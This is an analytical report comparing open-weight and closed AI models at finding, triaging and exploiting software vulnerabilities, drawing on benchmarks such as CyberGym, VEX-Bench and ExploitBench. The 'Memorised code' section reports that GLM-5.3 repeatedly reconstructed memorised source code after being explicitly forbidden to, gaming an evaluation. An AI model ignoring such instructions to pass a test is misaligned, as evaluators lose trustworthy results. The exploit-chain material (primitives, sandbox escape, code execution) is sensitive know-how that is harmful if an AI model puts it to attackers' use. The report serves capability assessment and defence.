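AISLE spent less than $100 on model use for this work, a scan of OpenBSD and all the comparison tests. The result answers part of Semgrep's objection, because nobody had pointed the scanner at the vulnerable functions. It doesn't show that open-weight models can match Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, made the new finds. AISLE gave the open-weight models only files it already knew contained a bug. On the file with the 26-year-old error, GPT-OSS-120b succeeded in all four runs and GPT-OSS-20b in all three, so either could plausibly have made the original find. However, that file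 came from a small model's results, so the test favours bugs that small models can recognise.

The scanner also misses many bugs. It reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort expects it to miss most complex logical errors, and does not report that it rediscovered the OpenBSD SACK flaw. Scanning everything also leaves someone with hundreds of reports to check, so some of the difficulty shifts from choosing where to look to triaging the results.

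Other tests found that the system around a model matters a great deal. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, matched Opus throughout. SRLabs, a security consultancy, ran a small Qwen model on a laptop against a financial app and a voting app. It produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6, taking under 90 minutes per app. This is weak evidence of equal skill, because the lists may differ in how many real bugs they contain.

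### Flaws with no suspicious line

Memory errors are usually visible in the code, for example as a copy into a fixed buffer, but other flaws come from code that is missing. A website might let a customer who opens their own invoice, number 1001, also open invoice 1002, which belongs to someone else, because it doesn't check who is asking. Security researchers call this an insecure direct object reference. To find one, a model has to work out who should have access to what, and then notice that the code never checks.

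Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reports a test of this kind on real open-source projects. All models received the same instructions, including a definition of the flaw and a suggested way to investigate. Recall is the share of known flaws that a model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct.

| Model | Type | Recall | Precision |
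|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 23.5% | 80.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 14.3% | 68.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 13.9% | 81.6% |

The open-weight models were usually right when they reported a flaw, but they missed most of the flaws. Kimi K3, the best of them, found less than half as many as Opus 5. Semgrep warns that results vary from run to run, and oddly, GLM-5.3 ranked below its predecessor and Opus 4.8 below Opus 4.7. Variation of a few points would still leave a wide gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 5.

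Repeated runs might close some of it. If each run of GLM-5.3 found a fresh random 13.9% of the flaws, the share found after n runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.139)^n

which reaches 59% after six runs, about the same as one run of Opus 5. Semgrep's figures for cost per confirmed flaw, $0.15 for GLM-5.3 and $0.44 for Opus 5, imply that the six runs would together cost about half as much as the single run. In practice a model tends to miss the same difficult flaws each time, so six runs would find less than this, and false alarms would accumulate. The calculation shows what AISLE's case for cheap, broad scanning depends on. Repetition helps with flaws that a model sometimes recognises, and does nothing for those it never does.

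Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also suggests that open-ended work is harder for open-weight models. GLM-5.2 did better on short, bounded tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended vulnerability research on real targets.

### What CyberGym asks

The most widely quoted evidence that open-weight models have caught up at finding bugs comes from CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its 1,507 tasks cover 188 software projects and use real flaws that OSS-Fuzz, an automated bug-finding service, had found by April 2025. In the usual version, Level 1, the model receives the vulnerable source code and a written description of the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the corrected one.

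This tests whether a model can reproduce a known bug. The description tells the model that a flaw exists and often roughly where it is, so most of the search is already done. CyberGym also has a version without the description, Level 0, which is closer to finding a new bug. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, reports that an older model, GPT-4.1, solved 3.45% of tasks from the source code alone, 9.36% when also given the description, and 17.12% when given the crash report and the fix as well.

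CyberGym also tests whether a model can build a file that reaches the flaw, which takes more than recognizing it. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested small Qwen models on ten of the tasks, using a single graphics processor. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the model named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the flaw. Success depended on whether it then turned that explanation into a working input.

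In 13 of the 36 runs on a task involving an image decoder, every file the model produced began with the wrong identifying bytes. The decoder rejected these files before reaching the vulnerable code, so all 13 runs failed. Of the 16 runs that had the bytes right from the start, 12 succeeded. Across the ten tasks, the success rate fell steeply as the benchmark's own crashing file got larger, probably because a larger file has to satisfy many more rules of its format. By contrast, two tasks accepted almost any input, including an empty file.

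A CyberGym score can therefore overstate a model's ability to find flaws, because the description contains much of what the model would otherwise have to find. It can also understate a model's ability to recognise flaws, because a model may fully understand a bug and still fail to build the file. Since a fuzzer originally found all the flaws, the test contains few of the missing-permission errors on which the open-weight models did badly.

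### The 84.5% score

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's model and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) and Reuters both attributed the 83.8% to Mythos 5, but Z.ai's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, lists it under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, and if its classifiers passed any tasks to a weaker model, the score understates what Mythos 5 can do.

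Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 itself, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, with one attempt per task and no time limit. It removed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access so the model could not look up the answers. Z.ai did not say who ran the other models or under what settings. Four days after the announcement, noze found no entry for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym's own leaderboard.

The lead is also only 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of 1,507 tasks. Chance alone gives a single run at this level a standard error of about 0.9 points. The August version of DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 83.3% in the same table. These results support the conclusion that two open-weight models scored close to the leading closed models.

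Epoch AI suspects that the test has reached its ceiling, which could explain why the four scores are so close together. But the security company NSFOCUS has scored considerably higher by building a structured workflow around the model, based on its attack specialists' methods. Its system solved 93.63% of the Level 1 tasks with GLM-5.2, which scored 77.2% in Z.ai's table, and 95.02% in a later run. These are a vendor's results for its own product, and NSFOCUS also contributes findings to Z.ai's disclosure programme. However, a top score of about 95% would fit the estimate that 5% of the descriptions are too vague to act on.

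The scores near 84% may therefore be the most that current models can reach in an ordinary harness, and the test's own limit may be about ten points higher. NSFOCUS's workflow added 16 points to GLM-5.2's score, more than twice the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best result in Z.ai's table. An attacker or defender could gain more from a good harness than from a slightly newer model.

According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 is better at reviewing code, finding flaws and verifying them than at deeper exploitation. The company does not claim that the model matches frontier models at every stage of an attack.

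### Z.ai's 2,436 findings

Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai opened a public ledger of software flaws, with 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the findings critical or high severity. Axios reports that the company credits its GLM models in general, so the total does not measure GLM-5.3 alone.

On 18 August 2026, the ledger listed 53 findings as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, which keeps the details private while maintainers prepare fixes. People outside the programme could therefore check at most 53 findings, about 2% of the total. The number confirmed as real is not public. An embargo is normal for unfixed flaws and does not suggest that the remaining findings are false.

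People and other software also contributed an unknown amount. The security company Clouditera submitted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities together submitted another 537, and NSFOCUS submitted 205. As noze argues, these totals come from a coordinated disclosure programme and don't show what a model can find by itself.

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists 37,966 candidate flaws. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 valid, which is 94.2% of those reviewed but only 16% of all candidates. The share of valid flaws among the rest could be lower if Anthropic sent its most convincing findings for review first. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing. Totals like these depend on how much code each programme scanned and how many people took part, so the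 difference between Anthropic's and Z.ai's totals can't be used to calculate how far Z.ai's models trail Anthropic's.

### Memorised code

Another weakness of testing discovery on open-source software is that a model may have read the software during training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October 2026 evaluation in which Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular reviewed transcripts of successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of those runs.

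A model that has memorised the original file can find the planted bug by comparing the altered copy with the original. The instructions for these tests allowed this. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so. Cutting off internet access does not prevent a model from using memorised code, because the code is already in its parameters.

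The 80% figure includes successes where memory gave the model an early clue and others where it supported a finding the model had already reached, so it is not the share of successes that were false. Suppose GLM-5.3 solved 50 of 100 tasks and memory contributed to 40 of those. Without memory, the model might have solved anywhere from 10 to 50. A range that wide is enough to change which older closed model GLM-5.3 appears to match, which would shift the estimated lag by months.

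Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear which way this skews the measured lag. If closed and open-weight models gain equally from memory, both scores are too high but the lag between them may be about right. If GLM-5.3 relies on memory more than closed models do, its lag in finding bugs is longer than the tests suggest. Pogorelec gives no comparable percentage for closed models.

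Memory of this kind should help much less with a zero-day. When a bug has been in the code for decades, every version a model could have read contains it, so the model has no correct version to compare it with. Memory is less of a problem in AISLE's FreeBSD and OpenBSD tests for the same reason. DeepSeek R1, for example, came out more than a year before either flaw became public. Memory is more of a problem in CyberGym, because its flaws and their fixes had been public for at least a year when Z.ai ran GLM-5.3. Nobody has published a measurement of how much memory contributes to CyberGym scores.

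### How long the lag is

Defenders with Mythos Preview had no head start in recognizing flaws as plain as the FreeBSD overflow. Cheap open-weight models that already existed could spot the bug when given the right function, and with AISLE's scanner they could usually spot it when given the right file. For subtler flaws, the only evidence is that one open-weight model fully explained the OpenBSD bug after a strong hint. These tests don't give a value for the stage lag defined earlier, because nobody has established when a closed model first reached the same level.

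GLM-5.3's weights became public in late August 2026, about eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos 5. If the two models' scores for reproducing known bugs are comparable, open-weight models trailed by about eleven weeks at that level, or longer if an earlier closed model had already scored about 84%. Eleven weeks is shorter than the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated for cyber skills in general, but it applies only to reproducing bugs from a description.

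No test in 2026 shows when an open-weight model reaches Mythos Preview's level at finding bugs unaided. Kimi K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.7 at finding missing permission checks but far worse than Opus 5, which suggests a lag for flaws that require reasoning about a whole application. The lag is probably much shorter for common memory errors, since a $100 scan with a weak model found a 26-year-old bug in an operating system's kernel. Attackers can use whatever bugs a cheap scan finds, even if Mythos Preview found different ones, as long as they can pick the usable bugs out of hundreds of reports.

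## Judging which findings are real and exploitable

Triage means deciding whether a reported bug is real, whether an attacker can reach it, and whether reaching it could give the attacker control. A bug can meet some of these conditions and not others. Suppose the company with the 64-byte user-name buffer ran a program in front of its file server that cut every name to 32 characters. The overflow would still be a mistake in the code, but nobody outside could trigger it.

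### Rare bugs and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real bugs that a model flags. Specificity is the share of sound functions that it clears, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity. How much a reviewer can trust a model's bug report depends on both rates and on how rare bugs are.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a bug. A model with 90% sensitivity would flag 9 of those 10, along with some of the 9,990 functions without bugs.

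| False-alarm rate | Specificity | Real bugs flagged | Sound functions flagged | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 9 | 1,998 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 99% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

A reviewer would read about 223 reports for each real bug in the first case and 12 in the second. For half the reports to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would uncover only one more bug.

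This problem doesn't show up in tests with roughly equal numbers of buggy and sound functions. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave single functions to six closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the sound functions. The team's own model, trained from an 80-billion-parameter open-source model, wrongly flagged 9.7%, and about 90% of its reports were correct. In the 10,000-function program, a model with the same error rates would raise about 970 false alarms and find 8 real bugs, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct.

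A second check can remove most false alarms. If another reviewer with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate examined the 109 reports in the table's second row, about 8 real bugs and 1 false alarm would remain. This assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but a model that checks its own work may well repeat its earlier mistakes.

### The corrected FreeBSD function

AISLE's first test on the FreeBSD overflow measured only whether models could detect a real flaw, because all the code it gave them was vulnerable. A reader then found that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw after the fix, so Fort ran the vulnerable and corrected functions through the models again, usually three times each. Every model found the bug in every run on the vulnerable version. On the corrected version, only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs. Qwen3 32B was right in two and Codestral, a coding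 model from Mistral, in one. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 wrongly reported a flaw in every run, as did Gemma 4 31B in its single run.

The models cleared the safe code in only 6 of 19 runs. Their perfect detection scores don't by themselves show that they can tell vulnerable code from safe code, since a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored the same. The most common mistaken argument was that an attacker could bypass the new check by supplying a negative length. FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative, and the bypass would have failed under the rules of C anyway.

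AISLE's later scanner, which makes the model challenge its own findings, removed many of these errors. Fort found that GPT-OSS-20b and the much larger closed model GPT-5.4 did not flag the corrected flaw in any of their three runs. However, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3 32B now sometimes missed the real flaw. This self-checking may not be the only cause of the misses, because the scanner also had to search a whole file.

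The same scanner produced far more false positives on a larger target. *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent trial on about 50 FreeBSD files, using open-weight models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Gemma 4 31B flagged 157 candidates, and the scanner's triage kept 30. The tester checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, a locking error unrelated to the known overflow.

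The tester then added a stage in which the model traced each finding back to where outside data enters and checked whether an attacker controlled the relevant value. With the same model, this stage cut the 30 findings to 5, which still needed checking by hand. GPT-OSS-20b's list fell from 21 to 4. In a separate check, the new stage kept the known overflow in all five runs, so it was not simply rejecting everything.

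Single runs can be misleading. Gemma missed the known overflow in the full scan because it hallucinated a length check, but it found the overflow in all 17 repeat runs on that file. It also wrongly flagged the corrected code once, then cleared it six times out of six. Because results vary between runs, AISLE's scores of three out of three or none out of three are also rough estimates.

### One harmless query

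Fort also tested for false alarms with a short Java program from the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of exercises for security scanners. The program puts a user's input into a list between two fixed words, removes the first word, and uses the second remaining item in a database query. That item is the other fixed word, so the user's input never reaches the query, although the code looks like a textbook case of letting an attacker insert database commands.

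AISLE tested more than 25 models. GPT-OSS-20b and Kimi K2 traced the list correctly, as did DeepSeek R1 in all four of its attempts and Qwen3 32B in three of four. Several larger or more expensive closed models failed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.5. Fort describes the pattern as close to inverse scaling, in which smaller models do better than larger ones.

The results don't fit that description well. GPT-OSS-120b failed, but so did small closed models such as GPT-5.4 nano. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right every time. Among Anthropic's models, the early ones failed, several later ones got partial or borderline marks, and Opus 4.6 passed. AISLE first ran the test in May 2025, so some of the closed models that did badly were already old when it published the results in April 2026.

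One snippet also can't measure specificity, which is a rate over many pieces of sound code. Fort thinks the example was almost certainly in the training data of large models. *OpenAnt* (2026) adds that the benchmark's cases contain artefacts from which a model can guess the type of flaw without analysing the code. Grading also depended partly on judgement. AISLE marked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as borderline, as it traced the list correctly but still opened with a warning about a critical flaw. The test shows that some small open-weight models can follow data through a few lines of code, but it doesn't reliably rank models at triage. GPT-OSS-120b got this snippet wrong, though it was the best model on the corrected FreeBSD function.

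### From a crash to a vulnerability

CyberGym, the Berkeley benchmark for reproducing known bugs, also provides evidence on triage. Models sometimes crashed a program after its maintainers had fixed the target bug, so they had triggered something else. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports 759 of these crashes. When the researchers ran the same inputs on the latest versions of the programs, 35 still caused a crash. They worked out the causes by hand, removed duplicates and were left with 9 new bugs. The paper's introduction gives 10, but its detailed account and overall total both support 9.

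That is 1.2% of the original crashes, but the other 98.8% were not false alarms. Most of the crashes no longer occurred in current versions, and others shared a cause. Some exposed incomplete fixes, of which the team identified 18. A fairer measure of the yield is a separate search in which two closed OpenAI models looked for any bug in the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to 7 confirmed new bugs, and GPT-5 caused 56, which led to 22. Although these crashes were reproducible in current software, manual review confirmed fewer than half as separate new bugs.

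AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error reproducibly, but it doesn't detect most logic flaws. For example, a website can show customers each other's invoices without crashing. A crash also doesn't show what an attacker would gain from the bug or whether an attacker can reach it, since a test program may call an internal function with data that no real application would pass to it.

A working exploit settles all three questions. But Semgrep points out that keeping only findings with a working exploit discards real vulnerabilities that the model could not exploit.

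A model and a program's maintainers can disagree widely about which findings are vulnerabilities. In May 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had labelled five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, as confirmed vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered.

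A larger batch followed in November, when an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with material for reproducing it. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

91% of the reports described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. The project had recently adopted stricter criteria for what counts as a vulnerability, which probably lowered the 11% figure.

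Anthropic's figures also show that a model can be better at finding real bugs than at judging their severity. By May 2026, reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard later gave a figure of 94.2% for valid findings, which covers only whether the bugs were real. That figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decided not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

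### Open-weight and closed models on the same cases

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Most software relies on components that other people wrote, and a known flaw in a component may not affect every program that includes it. The program might never call the faulty function, or its default settings might block the attack. In each of the benchmark's 75 cases, a model receives a real project and the public identifier of a flaw in one of the project's components. The model has to look up the flaw, search the project and decide whether the project is affected. Five annotators with security experience prepared the correct answers, taking about 30 minutes per case.

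Only 22 of the 75 projects were affected, so a model that always answered "not affected" would be right 71% of the time. Recall in the table means the same thing as sensitivity.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 89.3% | 88.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 88.4% | 76.3% | 87.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 84.4% | 77.8% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | 84.0% | 74.6% | 68.2% |
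| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 81.8% | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 81.8% | 74.5% | 66.7% |

The two best open-weight models correctly cleared unaffected projects about as often as Opus 4.6. Calculated from the published figures, the rates were roughly 91% for the open-weight models, 89% for Opus 4.6 and 96% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 caught the most affected projects, about 19 of 22, while GPT-5.5 caught 16 and the two open-weight models caught 15 each. The open-weight models were also much cheaper. V4-Pro cost $0.075 per case, compared with $1.08 for GPT-5.5.

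All these models did much better than conventional tools. OSV-Scanner, which mainly matches component names and versions against a list of known flaws, had a precision of 27.4%. That is no better than picking projects at random, since 29.3% of them were affected.

These results are hard to convert into a time lag. V4-Pro came out 11 weeks after Opus 4.6 and scored 4.4 points lower on accuracy. If that difference is real, open-weight models needed more than 11 weeks to reach Opus 4.6's level at this task. But 4.4 points is about three cases, and V4-Pro's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points across its three runs. The closed models also ran in their developers' own harnesses, while the open-weight models ran in a general-purpose one, in which GPT-5.5 did worse than in its developer's.

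Open-weight models may use tools less well than frontier models. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested how well three older models rejected false alarms from conventional scanners on the full OWASP Benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did at least as well with software that let them explore the code in several steps as they did with a single prompt, but DeepSeek Chat did best without the software. On newer C and C++ code, Sonnet 4 recognised 95.5% of the false alarms when it could explore and 36.4% when it could not. The improvement came mainly from being able to move between files. V4-Pro showed a related weakness in VEX-Bench, where its results worsened in the largest projects while those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 held up.

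There is even less evidence on the third judgement, whether an attacker could use a bug to take control. VEX-Bench tests whether models can tell if a known flaw affects a project, but does not require an exploit. Fort asked seven small models about the exploitability of the FreeBSD overflow, and all of them correctly identified key defences as missing. However, the prompt had told them about those defences. The test also included no unexploitable bugs, so it did not measure how often the models would wrongly call a bug exploitable.

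Researchers have hardly measured the triage lag. VEX-Bench covers models chosen before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were released, and it does not include Mythos Preview. The stage-lag formula requires results from successive closed and open-weight models on the same set of exploitability judgements, and no published test provides them. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that evidence on open-weight models is comparatively scarce across vulnerability research as a whole.

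### What a false alarm costs

Maintainers have to examine every plausible report, because ignoring a real one could leave their users exposed. An attacker can stop at the first bug that works. Take the 109 reports from the earlier example, 9 of them real. An attacker who checked them in random order would reach the first real bug after an average of

(109 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 11 checks

That is about five and a half hours of work at the half-hour per case that VEX-Bench's annotators needed. The maintainers would need about 55 hours to go through the whole list.

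The advantage shrinks if few of the real bugs are usable. If only one of the nine could give an attacker control, the attacker would need 55 checks on average, half the maintainers' workload. With the 20% false-alarm rate and one usable bug, the attacker would need about 1,000 checks. Checking whether a bug is usable can also take much longer than half an hour. Poor triage can therefore still hold back attackers who need a rare kind of bug.

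Attackers can tolerate a low sensitivity, though. They can keep only the reports that produce a crash, or even a working exploit, because missing one bug matters little to them as long as another remains. A maintainer who used the same filter would be in danger, since someone else might exploit a discarded bug. Filtering by trying to build exploits also depends on the model's skill at exploit development, which makes the triage lag hard to separate from the exploit-development lag.

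An attacker's false alarms waste only the attacker's own time and computing budget, but defenders also have to deal with other people's, because anyone with a cheap model can send maintainers a mistaken report. Fort blames such reports for the end of curl's bug bounty programme. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote on its disclosure dashboard that human triage and review were the rate-limiting step (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Some maintainers asked to receive findings without waiting for outside review. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent had not had this review, so the maintainers had to find any false alarms themselves.

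Defenders also have some advantages. They can fix a bug without establishing whether anyone could exploit it, so they can sometimes skip the hardest judgement. A company also knows how it has configured its systems, which an outsider may have to guess. An attacker can test freely on a private copy of open-source software, but a failed attempt against a company's live server may alert the company. Defenders with a strong closed model may also get fewer false alarms. According to Anthropic, the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

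## Writing reliable exploits for memory corruption

Turning a crash into control of a program takes several steps, and each depends on the one before. In a web browser they are roughly these:

1. The attacker makes the bug do something predictable, such as reading or changing data that belongs to a web page. This is the first exploit primitive.
2. The browser keeps a page's data in a walled-off area of memory, which is one kind of sandbox. The first primitive works only inside that area, so the attacker has to find a way out.
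3. Outside the sandbox, the attacker works out where the program keeps its code and gains the ability to change memory anywhere in the program.
4. The attacker makes the processor run code of their choosing, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution.

At the end of this, the attacker typically controls one browser tab. Another sandbox still separates the tab from the rest of the computer.

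In early 2026, writing an exploit cost far more than finding the bug. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, it cost about ten times as much. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February could barely develop exploits even in simulations with most defences switched off.

The small models AISLE tested in April had similar trouble. When Fort asked them about exploiting the FreeBSD overflow, the open-weight models reasoned sensibly about the attack but did not work out how to deliver an attack too large for the space available, which the real exploit depended on. A model with tools to run its attempts might have got further.

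### When the attacker gets one try

An exploit can fail even if its logic is sound. When the memory layout is randomised, an exploit that assumes the wrong layout usually crashes the target.

Suppose an exploit works 30% of the time. On a private test machine, the attacker can keep restarting the program, and the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^10 = 97%

Against a real company, the first failure might crash the server and leave a report that leads the defenders to the bug. The attacker's chance of success is then close to 30%. Unreliability is a bigger problem for attacks that chain several bugs, because the probabilities multiply. Three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time, compared with 97% for three steps that each work 99% of the time.

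Cheng and colleagues note that stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell, since a buyer may be able to use one only once. They describe a bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine for which public exploits worked only some of the time. Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that Seunghyun Lee, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had once discussed with the author of the original exploit. The two had dismissed the plan as too complex.

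How reliably an exploit works is different from how reliably a model can write one. If a model writes a stable exploit in one run out of ten, an attacker can pay for ten runs in private and use the one that worked. A model that always writes unstable exploits is less useful against a target that allows only one attempt.

### Sixteen checks on 41 browser bugs

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far each model gets in exploiting a bug. Most security benchmarks record only whether a model succeeded, and many count a crash as success. *ExploitBench* uses 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, two kinds of code that websites send to a browser. Chrome, Edge and many other programs include V8. It is hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each bug.

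The model receives V8's source code, a short description of the bug, the patch that fixed it and a set of debugging tools. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The model doesn't have to discover the bug, and the patch shows where the fault lies. It must turn the bug into the most powerful exploit it can, with V8's normal defences switched on.

Lee and Brumley check 16 capabilities, which they group into five tiers.

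| Tier | What the model must achieve | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Run the faulty code | 2 |
| Trigger | Make the vulnerable version misbehave in a way the fixed version does not | 3 |
| Engine primitives | Read, change or forge data inside V8's sandbox | 4 |
| General primitives | Locate the program's code, and read or change memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| Control | Redirect the processor, then run chosen code | 2 |

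A program grades the exploits, without a human or an AI judge. To test whether a model can read memory, for example, the grader stores a random number and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the test three times with the memory rearranged, and gives credit only if the exploit passes every time. An exploit that works two times out of three may get no credit.

This rule catches submissions that rely on fixed memory addresses, a common shortcut that fails once the memory changes. Lee and Brumley found 429 of them. The rule also makes it harder to score by copying a published exploit from training data. The models seemed to recall general techniques rather than whole exploits, though Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

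An exploit that earns a full score is still not a usable attack. The grader uses one known version of V8 in a controlled setting, while a real attacker may not know which version the victim runs or what state its memory is in. The attacker would also need a useful payload and a way past security software, both of which Lee and Brumley deliberately left out.

### Where models stalled in May 2026

Each model attempted each bug three times. The table counts the bugs on which a model reached each tier in at least one attempt. The last column counts only code execution, the higher of the two control checks.

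| Model | Type | Trigger | Engine primitives | General primitives | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both open-weight models mostly got as far as the crash but not to a first exploit primitive. The best publicly available closed models could build primitives but almost never escaped the sandbox. Once out of the sandbox, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of 21 bugs.

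Accounts of these results use the number 21 for two different counts. In the table, it is the number of bugs on which Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox. Cheng and colleagues also count 21 bugs on which the model reached code execution in either the standard runs or a second set, in which the harness sent reminders to keep working or to wrap up. The model reached code execution on 18 bugs in the standard runs and 16 with reminders. The combined count reflects up to six attempts per bug.

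GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one bug when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The benchmark's scoreboard later showed code execution on two bugs for a model using its developer's tool.

Most models' success depended heavily on the type of bug. They did best when V8 mistook one type of WebAssembly data for another, because the relevant code is compact and a model can follow it from start to finish. They did worst on bugs in the compiler that translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. These bugs depend on the order and timing of several translation stages, and often don't cause a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded on some bugs of both kinds.

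Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models were limited by their reasoning rather than by their number of turns. Many of the stalled runs had turns left, which supports this. Their own timings don't match their other argument, that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last. In runs that got that far, Mythos Preview needed an average of 139 turns to build its first engine primitive and 206 to build its first general one. The limit was 300, so more turns might well have raised Mythos Preview's score, but probably wouldn't have helped a model that had stopped making progress after 150.

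The reminders also had large and uneven effects. With them, GPT-5.5 built engine primitives on 22 bugs instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro built them on 8 instead of 16. Kimi K2.6 went from 0 to 3, and GLM-5.1 stayed at 3.

Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run. On the bugs where it reached code execution at all, it typically did so in two runs out of three, so an attacker could expect to spend about $300 per exploit on those bugs, far less than weeks of a specialist's time would cost. GLM-5.1 cost $6.49 per run but never got out of the sandbox, so it did not offer a cheaper way to get an exploit.

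### The open-weight climb from June to August

CAISI reports a model's ExploitBench score as the percentage of all available checks that the model passed. The table lists CAISI's scores alongside two that Z.ai reported and one from a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AISI. The last column assumes that all 16 checks apply to every bug.

| Model | Type | Reported by | Score | Checks passed per bug |
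|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | Z.ai | 78.0% | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | CAISI | 57.2% | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Z.ai | 54.4% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | CAISI | 40.7% | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | CAISI | 38.1% | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | CAISI | 21.4% | 3.4 |

The best open-weight score rose from 21% to 54% in about ten weeks, from GLM-5.2 in June to GLM-5.3 in August, passing the scores of two strong closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

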